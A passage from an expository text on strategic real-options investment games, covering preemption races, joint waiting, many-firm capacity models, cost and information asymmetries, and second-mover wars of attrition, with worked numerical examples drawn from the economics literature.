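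Before anyone starts research, nobody can win the patent, so both firms can wait safely. Once one firm starts, the other may lose the patent at any time, so waiting is worth less to it and it invests sooner. This shortens the leader's head start. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one of them starts to sprint.

Her formulas give the following thresholds when a laboratory costs 100 and has a 2% chance of success each year, the interest rate is 4%, and the patent's value has 40% volatility and no expected growth.

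| Plan | First laboratory starts when the patent is worth | Second starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 707 | 1,200 |
| Joint waiting | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| One owner of both laboratories | 1,246 | 1,800 |

A firm with no rival would start at 1,120. Joint waiting is an equilibrium here, and both firms prefer it to the race. But a single owner of both laboratories would do better by opening one earlier and keeping the other in reserve, whereas the rivals wait a long time and then open both at once. Weeds calls joint waiting the best achievable cartel, because the better plan would require the firms to agree on who goes first and perhaps to compensate the one that waits.

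Numerical examples in the paper suggest that joint waiting becomes more likely when the patent's value is more volatile or when research succeeds more slowly. If success comes almost immediately, the firms race down to the break-even point, as in the earlier winner-takes-all case. Higher interest rates favour joint waiting in these examples, but Boyer and colleagues find the reverse for building plants.

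Steg classifies this model as a new market with a higher interest rate, which would make joint waiting impossible. That equivalence seems to hold only after one of the firms has started research. Until then, no laboratory threatens the opportunity, and the ordinary interest rate applies. Each firm would lose this period of safety if its rival started research, so the period supports joint waiting as existing profits do in the other models.

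### Building booms in falling markets

Holding back can also end abruptly when demand falls. Take the firms from the earlier example with 20% volatility, which cannot sustain joint waiting. Suppose the opportunity appears when demand is already 12. This is above the follower's threshold of 11.4, so if either firm invests, the other will follow at once. Each would then earn an extra 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 a year, less than the 4 a year in interest it gives up by spending 100. Both firms can therefore wait for demand to rise.

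If demand instead falls below 11.4, a follower would no longer invest immediately, so the first firm to invest could have the new market to itself for a while. Each firm therefore tries to invest first, even though demand has not risen enough to justify investing. When demand is just below 11.4, both almost certainly invest at the same moment. Each then has a business worth about 271, whereas its old one would have been worth 286 if neither had invested.

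Grenadier (1996), in *The Strategic Exercise of Options*, used this mechanism to explain why developers sometimes build while demand and property values are falling, which observers often regard as irrational. In the model, two owners earn rent from old buildings and can replace them. A new building takes time to construct and reduces the rent on the neighbour's old one.

Steg finds that Grenadier's explanation requires a large loss to the neighbour. In the simple case of β = 2 and no growth, Steg's approach implies that the old building must lose more than half the sum of its rent and the yearly interest on the cost of a new building. But losses that large also make it easier for the owners to avoid the race, because joint waiting is then an equilibrium too, provided that each new building earns at least a third as much when both are built as a single new one would. In most such markets,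 the boom therefore happens only if the owners fail to settle on joint waiting, which both would prefer.

### Why firms might still race

The race remains an equilibrium even when joint waiting is available. If each firm expects the other to invest at the preemption point, neither can do better by holding back. Fudenberg and Tirole argued that an equilibrium that is better for everybody is the most reasonable one to expect. Weeds agrees and describes the race in such cases as "attack as a means of defence", which is somewhat irrational because both firms would gain by coordinating.

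This argument seems too optimistic when the gain from waiting is small. At 45% volatility in the example, a firm at X = 15 is worth 431.1 if both keep waiting, 430.3 if it invests first, and only 397.0 if its rival invests first. Waiting can therefore gain the firm less than 1 but lose it more than 33. If the firm sees more than about a 2% chance that its rival is about to invest, and it can invest first, it should. The rival can make the same calculation, and each may worry that the other has made it.

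The value a firm places on waiting also depends on which equilibrium it expects. *Real Options and Game Theoretical Approaches to Real Estate Development Projects* (Gabrieli and Marcato, 2010) compares rules for valuing a development when a game has more than one equilibrium. A developer who assumes the worst equilibrium for itself places a lower value on deferring than one who gives the equilibria equal odds. The pessimistic developer may therefore build now when the other would wait, which would make a preemption race more likely.

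Firms that do expect joint waiting still have to settle on when to invest. Many joint thresholds can be equilibria, and two equal firms both prefer the highest, Xⱼ. But if one firm expects the other to invest at a lower threshold, its best response may be to invest at the same moment. Steg shows that this can happen even when investment by both leaves them no better off than before, so both pay for a project that they would prefer neither undertook.

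## What happens to the option value as the number of firms grows

Two firms can sometimes wait together, but most markets have more than two possible investors, and few firms invest only once. In *Option Exercise Games*, Grenadier (2002) modelled any number of identical firms that keep adding capacity in arbitrarily small steps. He concluded that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting, so firms invest at very near zero NPV.

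### Many firms, small steps

Suppose that a unit of capacity costs 100 and produces one unit a year forever, at no running cost. All firms sell at the same price P, which rises with demand X and falls with the industry's total capacity Q:

P = X × Q^(−1/η)

Here η is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. While no firm builds, the price rises and falls with X.

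A firm that adds a unit earns P on it, but it also lowers the price of everything it already sells. Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, explains that a firm takes this fall in price into account only in proportion to its market share. With n equal firms, the loss on existing sales is P/(nη), so the new unit adds P × (1 − 1/(nη)) to the firm's revenue. Grenadier's firms apply the lone firm's rule to that smaller amount, which gives the price at which they build:

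P* = β/(β − 1) × (r − μ)I / (1 − 1/(nη))

At the rates used so far, β is 2 and the numerator is 8. The table takes an elasticity of 1.5.

| Number of firms | They build when the price reaches | A new unit is then worth | Premium over cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 300 | 200% |
| 2 | 12 | 150 | 50% |
| 3 | 10.3 | 129 | 29% |
| 5 | 9.2 | 115 | 15% |
| 10 | 8.6 | 107 | 7% |
| 50 | 8.1 | 101 | 1% |
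| No limit | 8 | 100 | 0% |

The monopolist in the first row invests at 24, while the lone owner in the earlier example invested at 8. The thresholds differ because that owner had only one plant to build and no existing sales that a new plant could hurt.

The premium is 1/(nη − 1), which is also the markup over cost in the textbook Cournot model, where firms choose their quantities once and the market sets the price. The first few rivals eliminate most of the premium.

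### The threshold survives and the value does not

In the last row, firms build at 8, the same threshold as the lone owner's. Leahy (1993) had already found in *Investment in Competitive Equilibrium* that the lone firm's strategy can be optimal in a competitive market. A small firm can ignore what its rivals will do and still invest at the right time. This appears to contradict Grenadier's conclusion, because a firm that waits for 8, twice the break-even price of 4, seems to have kept the whole value of waiting.

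A firm in a competitive market keeps none of the option value. For a lone owner, a plant is worth 200 at an output price of 8 because the price can keep rising. In a competitive market, new firms enter whenever the price reaches 8, which stops it from rising further. The price can still fall, because firms cannot undo their investments.

| Price | Unit's value if nobody else can enter | Lone firm's opportunity to invest | Unit's value when others enter at 8 |
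|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 125 | 39.1 | 85.9 |
| 6 | 150 | 56.3 | 93.8 |
| 7 | 175 | 76.6 | 98.4 |
| 8 | 200 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

A competitive firm that builds when the price is 6 pays 100 for a project worth 93.8. If it builds when the price is 8, it breaks even, and it can never do better than that. Its option to invest is therefore worth nothing, whatever the current price.

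In every row, the last column is the first value minus the second. Later entry reduces the value of a unit by 100 × (P/8)², and the lone firm's opportunity to invest is worth the same amount. The lone firm builds when the unit's value covers its cost plus the opportunity it gives up, and the competitive firm builds when the unit's value, less the loss from later entry, covers its cost. Because the opportunity and the loss are equal, these conditions are the same equation. A firm that ignores its rivals overvalues both the unit and the chance to wait by the same amount, so it still builds at the right price.

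So the price at which firms enter is poor evidence about the value of waiting. Grenadier's ten firms build at 8.6, more than double the break-even price, yet their investments have an NPV close to zero once the calculation allows for later entry.

Here customers receive the option value as lower prices, whereas in the two-firm race the firms destroyed part of it by building early and building twice. A planner who weighed customers' gains against the cost of capacity would also build at 8.

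### What happens when firms can react

Each of Grenadier's firms decides at the outset how much capacity it will have at every level that demand might reach, and follows this plan whatever its rivals build. Economists call such a plan an open-loop strategy, while a closed-loop strategy also depends on what the other firms have actually done. Reinganum's firms, which committed to their adoption dates, also played open-loop strategies.

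*Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games* (Back and Paulsen, 2009) shows that Grenadier's thresholds stop being an equilibrium once firms can react. Suppose that firm A, one of the two firms that build at 12, builds a little at 11.9. If firm B sticks to its plan, it adds its own units anyway, and A has only helped to depress the price. If B can react, it sees that the price is still below 12 and holds off, so A has taken units that B would have built, each worth nearly 150 and costing 100. B has the same temptation at 11.8, and the undercutting stops only at 8. In the equilibrium Back and Paulsen describe, the option to delay has no value and all firms follow the simple NPV rule.

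B could not deter A by announcing that it would build regardless, because this threat is no more credible here than in the two-firm race.

Steg points out that preemption is no concern for firms that have committed to open-loop plans, which changes what Grenadier's result means. The premiums in the first table shrink because each firm has a smaller share of the market and so cares less about the market price, not because a rival might move first. When firms can preempt each other, two can be enough to bring the premium to zero.

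Two firms need not end up there, however. In the equilibria that Steg constructs to escape the "preemption trap", both firms build when the price reaches 8 + c/q, where q is the larger firm's capacity and c is a constant. A firm that builds more than its share becomes the larger one, which lowers the price at which both will build from then on. It gains some capacity today but sells all its output at lower prices later. Neither firm has to remember who overbuilt, because that shows in their capacities.

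The constant c has an upper limit. For two firms of equal initial size and an elasticity of 1.5, Steg's proof allows an initial threshold of at most 12, the same as Grenadier's. That threshold drops to 10 when both firms have doubled and to 8.4 when they have grown tenfold. Some of the value of waiting survives, but it shrinks as the industry grows.

Novy-Marx gets a more durable result from the difference between a large firm and a small one. The small firm has fewer existing sales for new capacity to hurt, so it is always willing to build at a slightly lower price than the large firm. It can therefore wait until the large firm is about to build, then build just before it. The equilibrium of this type that is best for both firms reproduces Grenadier's outcome, with equal firms building at 12.

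In another of Novy-Marx's equilibria, equal firms match each other's additions at once. Each knows that its rival will match any unit it builds, so both wait for the monopoly price of 24. This equilibrium breaks down if the firms observe each other's capacity with even a tiny error, because each will sometimes believe that it has fallen behind and build to catch up. The other responds, and the price immediately drops to 12.

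Novy-Marx declines to say which equilibrium firms would choose. In theory, therefore, two firms in the same market could build at 8, 12 or 24. That range is far wider than the change Grenadier's formula gives when any number of firms is added to the first two. What firms can observe and how they expect each other to respond seem to matter more than the number of firms.

### When firms have different things to lose

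Owners sometimes leave city-center lots empty even though property development is highly competitive and they could build at a profit today. Novy-Marx (2003), in *An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, argues that earlier models fail to explain this because they assume every firm has the same costs.

The owner of an empty lot who is considering a thirty-storey office tower faces little competition from a neighbour who would have to demolish a fifteen-storey apartment building and give up its rents. The neighbour may redevelop later, if the city needs sixty-storey towers and the empty lots are gone. Novy-Marx makes the same point about jumbo jets. A new jumbo would have damaged Boeing's large 747 business, while Airbus had no jumbo sales to lose.

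The model has infinitely many small firms. To expand, a firm must abandon its existing project, and the cost of a new project rises faster than its size. The firm with the smallest project has the least to give up, so it builds next and becomes the largest in the industry. The firms in effect take turns, and the firm whose turn it is has no rival with equally low costs.

Suppose that demand behaves as before and doubling a project's size quadruples its cost. Novy-Marx's formulas then imply that each firm rebuilds at about 2.9 times its old size. Just before it rebuilds, its right to expand is worth 75% as much as its existing business. With infinitely many firms, Grenadier's formula gives a premium of zero.

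Competition can even lengthen the delay in this model. New building dampens price increases but not decreases, so a firm about to invest faces more downside than upside. It therefore waits longer than the single-firm formula implies for a price with the same average growth and volatility.

Novy-Marx also says that competition leaves option premiums undiminished, but this is true only of the option's value relative to that of the existing business. Competition lowers both. The benchmark is the single-firm formula fitted to the same price behaviour, and a true monopolist would do better. The model also has no new entrants. This fits city-centre land, where nobody can create another empty lot, but in an industry where a new company can start from nothing at the same cost as everyone else, the incumbents' reluctance to damage their own business would protect little of the option value.

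### Why a third firm need not speed up the first investment

When each plant is large, the number of competitors has a less obvious effect on timing. *Investment in Oligopoly under Uncertainty* (Bouis, Huisman and Kort, 2006) adds a third firm to the two-firm race in a new market. In the earlier example of a plant that costs 100, if the active firms share a yearly revenue of X equally, three firms earn X/3 each.

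With three firms, the last to invest waits until X reaches 24. Once the first firm has invested, the other two race for second place, just as two firms race for first, and one of them invests at 12. With only two firms, the follower would wait until 16. The third firm therefore shortens the leader's time alone in the market, which makes leading less attractive. The first investment comes at X = 6, later than the 5.33 of the two-firm race but earlier than the lone owner's 8.

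| Number of firms | First investment at | Second at | Value of each firm at X = 4 | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | none | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 16.0 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 12.0 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 5.65 | 13.7 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 5.85 | 12.6 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Bouis and colleagues find the same zigzag in an example with up to ten firms. They remark that a policy maker who wants a market to start early should hope for an even number of competitors, though the difference between even and odd soon becomes negligible as the number grows. The number of rivals, whether factory owners or AI developers, is thus a poor predictor of how early the first will invest. It predicts their earnings much better, because rent equalization leaves every firm no better off than the last to invest, and each extra rival makes that last firm wait longer.

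Anything that discourages the third firm makes the second invest earlier and the first invest later, which Bouis and colleagues call the accordion effect. If three active firms earned X/4 each instead of X/3, the third would wait until X reached 32. Second place would then be worth more, so the second firm would invest at 10.7 instead of 12, and the first at 6.4 instead of 6. In the limit, where a third plant would earn nothing, two firms invest together at X = 8, and all three opportunities are worth zero. As in Leahy's market, firms invest at the lone owner's threshold and waiting has no value.

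A third firm can also hasten the first investment if having one rival reduces a firm's profit only slightly and having two reduces it a lot. Suppose that two active firms would earn 0.9X each and three would earn 0.3X each. In a two-firm market, the leader has little to gain from being alone, so it waits until X reaches about 7.3. With three firms, being second is almost as good as being first, but being third is much worse, so two firms invest together at 5.33. When β = 2, the first two invest together whenever a firm's profit with one rival is at least halfway between its profit with none and its profit with two. Higher volatility lowers the profit with one rival needed for this, so joint entry by the first two becomes more common in uncertain markets.

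## Whether a large lead restores the option to wait

In the races so far, every competitor pays the same price to invest, but real competitors often pay different prices. Pawlina and Kort (2004) note in *Real Options in an Asymmetric Duopoly* that one firm may borrow more cheaply, hold a government guarantee, or own equipment that is easier to upgrade. In the 1970s, for example, some manufacturers bought electronically controlled machinery that did little for their profits at the time but let them adopt microprocessors more quickly and cheaply in the 1980s.

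Their model gives two firms the same profits but different investment costs, and it has three kinds of equilibrium. In a preemptive equilibrium, the low-cost firm must allow for a rival that would otherwise invest first. In a sequential equilibrium, the rival never wants to invest first, so the low-cost firm waits as long as a lone owner would. In a simultaneous equilibrium, the two firms wait jointly, like the established firms described earlier.

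### How far behind a rival has to be

Take the two-firm race in a new market, where one plant earns X a year and two earn X/2 each. Firm A's plant still costs 100, but firm B's now costs 100k. As a follower, B waits until X = 16k. Its values of leading and following are

L = 25X − 100k − 0.78125X²

F = 0.390625X²/k

If k is 1.2, leading and following are worth the same to B at X = 6.9, which is B's preemption point. A can safely wait only until then, so it invests at 6.9 and B follows at 19.2. Pawlina and Kort show that even the slightest cost advantage determines which firm leads. The advantage also ends rent equalization for the leader. At X = 6.9, leading is worth 41.8 to A and following only 18.7, while both are worth 15.6 to B.

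| B's cost | A invests at | B invests at | A's value at X = 4 | B's value at X = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 16.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 110 | 6.1 | 17.6 | 11.1 | 5.7 |
| 120 | 6.9 | 19.2 | 14.0 | 5.2 |
| 131 | 8.0 | 21.0 | 15.5 | 4.8 |
| 150 | 8.0 | 24.0 | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 32.0 | 18.8 | 3.1 |

If B's cost is about 31% higher than A's, A can again wait the full time, until X = 8. Between 31% and 50%, B would still like to lead at some levels of demand, but A will have built before demand reaches them. When B's cost is 140, for instance, B prefers leading to following when X is between 9.2 and 14.4. When its cost is above 150, B never prefers to lead.

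A much smaller lead restores most of the value lost by investing early. When costs are equal, investing at 5.33 instead of 8 reduces the leader's value by 6.3, measured at X = 4. A's loss from investing early falls to 2.5 if B's cost is 110 and to 0.6 if it is 120. A's value keeps rising as B's cost increases further, because a higher-cost rival also invests later.

The required lead rises steeply as the second firm to invest stands to earn less. If each firm would earn 0.75X once both had invested, a cost gap of 12.5% would restore the full wait. If each would earn 0.25X, the gap would have to be 59%. If the second firm would earn nothing, B's plant would have to cost twice as much as A's, because B would be willing to invest as soon as it could break even, at X = 4k. A given lead therefore protects the option to wait least in the markets where preemption does the most damage.

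Volatility matters much less. When each firm earns 0.5X, the gap that restores the full wait is about 26% at 10% volatility and 32% at 30% volatility.

All of this assumes that demand starts low. If demand is already high when the market opens, the lower-cost firm may not invest first. *Real options in strategic investment games between two asymmetric firms* (Kong and Kwok, 2006) summarises earlier work which found that, in this case, either firm could invest first or both could invest at once.

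### How a disadvantage can pay

In the table, B loses whenever its own cost rises. That can change if the firms already earn profits that the leader's investment would reduce. In Pawlina and Kort's main example, each firm earns 0.5X before either invests. Then a firm earns 1.33X if only it has invested, 0.25X if only its rival has, and X if both have. The interest rate is 5%, growth 1.5% and volatility 10%. Their formulas give the following values when X = 4 and A's cost is 100.

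| B's cost | Outcome | First investment at | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | Both wait, then invest together | 12.3 | 62.8 | 61.9 |
| 113 | A invests early to stay ahead of B | 5.4 | 58.8 | 50.2 |
| 120 | A invests early to stay ahead of B | 6.3 | 62.8 | 52.6 |
| 123 | A waits as long as it likes | 7.4 | 64.2 | 55.4 |

As B's cost rises from 113 to 123, B becomes more valuable. A has less to fear from a weaker rival, so it invests later, and B keeps its old profits for longer. This gain outweighs the extra cost, which B will pay only in the distant future.

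A's value falls when B's cost rises from 112 to 113, even though A's lead is now larger. A weaker B would take longer to catch up, which makes leading just attractive enough for A to invest first instead of waiting with B. B foresees this and would rather invest first itself, so the firms race. This result depends on Pawlina and Kort's assumption that firms wait together whenever that is an equilibrium. If the firms would have raced anyway, B's extra cost helps A.

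Firms might even overpay for an advantage. Suppose both firms in this example face a cost of 120, and the government auctions a subsidy that would cut one firm's cost to 100. Pawlina and Kort calculate that the subsidy has a present value of 7.1, but each firm would bid up to 10.2 because the losing bidder would face a low-cost leader.

Having more investment opportunities than a rival can also make a firm less eager to lead. In *Strategic investment under uncertainty: why multi-option firms lose the preemption run*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) study a firm that can build twice and a rival that can build only once. Both choose when to build and how much capacity to add. In nearly all their examples the firm with one option invests first, although one might expect the firm with two to do so to keep its rival out.

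| Order of investment | Demand at each investment | Value of firm with two options | Value of firm with one option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-option firm leads | 122, 160, 251 | 154.2 | 118.7 |
| Two-option firm leads | 122, 138, 191 | 154.2 | 106.8 |

If the two-option firm built first, it would immediately face another race over its second plant. It would win that race too, but only by building again at 138, earlier and smaller than it would like. If it lets the one-option firm go first, that firm has no options left, and the two-option firm can freely choose when to build each of its plants. The one-option firm gains a long period alone in the market.

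The second option still has value even if its owner loses this race. If both firms had only one option, each firm would be worth 133.6. The extra option adds about 20 to its owner's value and takes about 15 from the rival's, but it hardly delays the first investment, which would come at 123 without it. Yu and colleagues find that the order can reverse when the growth rate of demand is almost as high as the interest rate.

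### Better products and earlier starts

A quality lead works like a cost advantage if it raises a firm's revenue by the same percentage whether or not the rival has invested. Kong and Kwok show that the timing of investment depends on cost divided by revenue, so earning 20% more in both situations has the same effect as paying one-sixth less for the plant.

However, a better product often matters most when customers can compare it with another. Suppose both plants cost 100 and either firm would earn X alone, but A would take more than half of a shared market. A invests when X reaches 5.9 if its share would be 60%, and 6.8 if it would be 65%. With a two-thirds share, A can wait until X reaches 8, even though it has no cost advantage. B no longer gains by investing first, because A would follow at 12 instead of 16 and leave B with only a third of the revenue.

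Pawlina and Kort argue that most other differences between firms can be restated as differences in cost. That seems too strong when one firm is better placed alone and the other is better placed in competition. If B would earn 10% less than A when alone but take 65% of a shared market, B invests first, at about 6.8. Kong and Kwok also conclude that if two unequal firms have the same preemption point, both will invest there and both will lose by it. This is doubtful, because at that point each firm is indifferent between leading and following, so neither has a reason to risk investing at the same time as the other.

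A head start in time is different because it can run out. Suppose B cannot build for another two years, after which it will be A's equal. A can wait safely for now. But if demand is between 5.33 and 16 when the two years are almost over, A should build just before B is ready, because a race would eliminate A's advantage, as in Riedel and Steg's example. Leads between AI developers are usually measured in months. Such a lead therefore only postpones the threat of preemption, unless the follower also has higher costs or a worse product.

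*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a firm that starts even slightly earlier can drive its rival out. In the paper's basic model, the chance of a discovery grows with a firm's accumulated research, and the patent is worth pursuing for one firm but not for two. The firm that starts first will also be the first to reach the point where it should carry on whatever its rival does. The rival knows that it would then have to quit at a loss, so it drops out at the start.

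The result holds only if the follower cannot overtake the leader. If research has two stages, the follower may stay in the race because it could get lucky in the first stage and move ahead. A follower can also catch up before the leader responds if the leader detects its change of course only after a lag. As that lag shrinks to zero, the smallest head start is again enough to make the follower drop out.

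But the leader in this model keeps its lead only by continuing to work. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that a firm that stops has left the race for good, so their result is about whether a head start will scare off a rival. It does not support the idea that a leader can pause while the rival is still working.

### When a rival's position is secret

A firm can use its lead only if it knows that it has one. In *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*, Lambrecht and Perraudin (1999) study two firms competing for a market with room for only one. Each firm knows its own cost, but only which costs its rival might have and how likely each is. Lambrecht and Perraudin compare this situation to the early growth of Wal-Mart, which opened discount stores in towns too small to support a second discount store.

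In their solution, the fear of preemption simply adds a number, h, to the option root in the lone firm's rule:

X* = (β + h)/(β + h − 1) × (r − μ)I

If demand rises 1% to a new high, the rival invests with a probability of about h per cent. In the earlier example, h = 1 lowers the threshold from 8 to 6, and a very large h lowers it to the break-even point of 4. Each additional hidden rival adds another h, so enough of them eliminate the value of waiting.

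Two firms that know they have identical costs would invest at 4 and gain nothing. Not knowing the rival's cost restores part of the wait, and restores more when that cost is harder to guess. In Lambrecht and Perraudin's main example, a lone firm invests at 1.56 times the break-even level. When the rival's cost could lie in a wide range, the average threshold is 1.30 times break-even, and the average firm keeps 41% of a lone firm's value. When the possible costs are close together, those figures drop to 1.04 and 4%.

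Secrecy has the opposite effect for a firm that is well ahead. Suppose h is 1.5, the firm's own cost is 100, and demand X is 4, its highest level so far. If the rival's cost is secret, the firm invests when X reaches 5.6, has a 60% chance of investing before its rival, and is worth 12.3.

| Rival's cost, if known | Firm invests at | Firm's value at X = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 110 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
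| 120 | 4.8 | 13.9 |
| 150 | 6.0 | 22.2 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 25.0 |

If the rival's cost is less than about 17% above the firm's own, the firm is better off not knowing it. Above that, it would prefer to know. The firm waits longer under secrecy than under full information if the rival's cost is below 140, and less time if it is above. Lambrecht and Perraudin also find that secrecy raises the two firms' combined value when their costs are close and lowers it when one has a clear advantage. When the advantage is very large, secrecy appears to raise their combined value again, but only because the weaker firm doesn't know how poor its chances are.

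Sometimes a firm does not know whether it has a rival. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) models two potential competitors that each discover the same opportunity at a random, secret time. They dissipate less of the rent than two firms that know about each other from the start, but a firm that turns out to have had no rival will often have moved too early. If discoveries are rare, each firm behaves almost as if it were alone, and if discoveries come very quickly, the firms lose the entire value of waiting. Bobtcheff and Mariotti add that the pressure is strong when firms first begin to move, then eases, then rises again.

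How a firm should interpret a rival's delay in investing depends on which information is private. In Lambrecht and Perraudin's model, each firm's cost is private and never changes, so a rival's delay is good news. Whenever demand reaches a new high and the rival still has not invested, the firm learns that the rival's cost is not as low as it might have been. If demand then falls, the firm faces no threat of preemption until demand returns to its previous peak.

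A rival's silence is less reassuring when the rival may be making progress. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms whose inventions improve in random steps. Neither firm can observe the other's progress, and each must decide when to patent. At first, a firm waits for a valuable invention, because its rival has probably achieved little. As time passes, the rival is more likely to be close to patenting, so the firm becomes willing to patent a less valuable invention. Eventually it acts as if the rival would patent after any further improvement, however small.

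Even so, these firms wait longer on average than they would if they could see each other's progress. With full information, competition immediately lowers the size of advance that firms will patent to a level that secretive firms approach only after a very long time. Leaks would therefore lead firms to patent smaller advances. But secrecy preserves only part of the value of waiting. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that if each firm's payoff depends only on its own invention, rivals always stop earlier than a team that pooled its information and shared the proceeds. Stronger patents may make rivals wait longer, because a patent that captures more of an invention's value also increases the reward for improving the invention before patenting it.

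## When following is better than leading

In the models of secret progress, rivals keep some of the value of waiting because neither can see how the other is doing. When both can see how the first investment turns out, they may wait too long. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, give the example of Zantac, an ulcer drug that succeeded as a second mover. A pioneer pays to find out whether regulators will approve a new kind of drug and how many patients will buy it, while a later entrant learns both by watching.

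If these benefits outweigh those of going first, the firms are in a war of attrition, in which each prefers the other to move first, so both delay. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in 1974 to describe animals fighting over prey.

### How long two firms wait for each other

Suppose a plant costs 100 and its market is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good market, the first firm's plant is worth 300 and the second firm's is worth 250. In a bad market, any plant is worth nothing. Nobody can tell which it is until one firm builds, and then both firms know at once.

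The leader spends 100 and expects 150 back, a gain of 50. The follower gets a worse plant than the leader but builds only if the market is good. It gains 150 in that case, so its position is worth 75.

A firm without a rival would build today, because waiting brings no new information and only costs it interest. With two firms, each would rather build than wait forever, but would rather wait if the other is about to build. In one equilibrium, firm A builds at once and B collects 75. In another, they swap roles.

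There is also an equilibrium that treats them alike, in which each firm moves at random, at a rate of λ per year. With an interest rate r of 4%, a firm that could have L = 50 today loses rL = 2 for each year it waits. In return, it has a chance of λ per year that its rival moves, which would raise its payoff from L to F = 75. The firm will randomise only if this cost and this benefit are equal:

λ(F − L) = rL, so λ = rL/(F − L) = 2/25 = 0.08

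Each firm therefore builds at a rate of 8% a year. The combined rate is 16%, so the expected wait until one of them builds is 1/0.16 = 6.25 years, and the chance that neither has built after ten years is one in five.

Each firm's expected payoff is only 50. It is willing to build today for a payoff of 50, so waiting cannot be worth more. Averaging the two roles gives the same figure. A firm is equally likely to lead or follow, which is worth an average of 62.5 on the day the first firm builds, and the delay until then reduces this by a fifth, to 50.

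Delay drives the follower's payoff down to the leader's, which is rent equalization in reverse. The pair loses 25 of a possible 125, an amount equal to the advantage of being second.

Raising the follower's payoff helps neither firm. If following were worth 100 instead of 75, each firm would move at a rate of 4% a year, the expected wait would double to 12.5 years, and each firm's expected payoff would still be 50. Adding rivals also lengthens the wait. If a third firm joined and every follower could still earn 75, the expected wait would rise from 6.25 to 8.3 years, because each firm would have two others that might move first.

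### A discount for the second firm

The same reasoning applies when demand fluctuates and the follower's advantage is a lower cost. In the earlier two-firm example with a plant that costs 100, suppose the second firm can copy the first and pay only 50. Dai and colleagues show that when the follower pays half as much or less, it enters immediately after the leader. The leader then never has the market to itself. Because it would pay the full 100 for half the market, it will not consider investing until X reaches 16, whereas a lone owner would invest at 8.

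At X = 16, leading is worth 100 and following is worth 150. A firm that waits gives up 8 a year in profit and saves 4 in interest, a net cost of 4. Dividing this by the 50 it would gain as the follower again gives a rate of 8%. The rate rises with demand, to 16% at X = 24, because waiting then costs more.

A smaller discount has a different effect. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, solve the game for any ratio of the two costs. Their formulas give the following results for a market that starts small.

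| Second firm's cost | First investment | Value of each firm at X = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | at 5.3 | 6.3 |
| 90 | at 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 80 | at 6.4 | 7.8 |
| 75 | at 8.0 | 8.3 |
| 70 | at random, from 8 upwards | 7.1 |
| 50 | at random, from 16 upwards | 6.3 |

A discount of up to 25% on the second plant weakens the race to invest first. At 25%, the first firm invests exactly when a lone owner would, and the only remaining loss is the cost of the second plant. At larger discounts, each firm waits for the other to invest first, and both lose value. When the second plant costs 50, each firm is worth no more than it would be without a discount, because the delay cancels the whole saving. A discount for the follower can therefore restore the option to wait, but only within a narrow range.

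The size of the loss also depends on whether the firms know who will go first. In Dai and colleagues' main example, where the leader pays twice as much as the follower, two firms that randomise lose 39% of what they could earn by cooperating. If both expect a particular firm to lead, they lose 28%. When demand is just above the threshold, a designated leader invests at once, but if the firms randomise, there is only a 4% chance that either enters within a year and a 15% chance within four. Dai and colleagues consider randomising more natural because it treats the firms alike. But real rivals are seldom identical, and a difference in size or reputation might settle who leads.

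### Why more demand can stop entry

When the discount is close to 25%, the advantages of leading and of following can both matter in the same market. Dai and colleagues find up to five regions of demand. The regions below apply if the second firm pays 76.

| Demand X | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 7.2 | Both wait for demand to grow |
| 7.2 to 9.0 | Both try to lead |
| 9.0 to 9.4 | Each enters at random, and the leader is alone until X reaches 12.2 |
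| 9.4 to 17.5 | Both wait, hoping to follow |
| Above 17.5 | Each enters at random, and the other follows at once |

Entry is certain at X = 8, but neither firm enters if the market opens at X = 12. A market that starts small and grows without jumps never reaches X = 12 with both firms still out, because one of them invests at X = 7.2.

If the second firm pays 70, however, entry can stall even as demand grows. Neither firm ever prefers to lead, and each enters at a rate of 56% a year when demand, X, is 8. If demand passes 8.5 before either has entered, neither enters until it reaches about 16.5, and then each does so at a rate of only 14% a year.

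Waiting is attractive to a firm at X = 11 because of how the value of leading changes around X = 11.2, the level at which the follower would enter. As demand approaches that level, the leader can expect less time alone, which cancels most of the gain from a bigger market. The value of leading therefore rises only from 38 at X = 10 to 40 at X = 11.2. Above 11.2, the follower would enter at once, so further growth no longer shortens the leader's time alone, and leading is worth 106 at X = 16.5. A firm at X = 11 therefore has little to lose if demand falls and a lot to gain if it rises.

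A choice of technologies can complicate the pattern. In Dahl and Stokkereit (2019), *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices*, the leader discovers whether its technology is very profitable or only slightly so. The follower sees the result and can copy the technology at a discount or try the other one at full price. In the case they analyse, the firms race to lead in two separate ranges of demand and are reluctant to lead outside those ranges.

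### When news arrives before anyone invests

In the attrition example, the firms learned nothing until one of them built. In *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003), public reports about the market arrive at random times. Each report is favourable or unfavourable, and is correct with a fixed probability above one half. The paper compares the firms to two football scouts who watch the same player before deciding whether to sign him.

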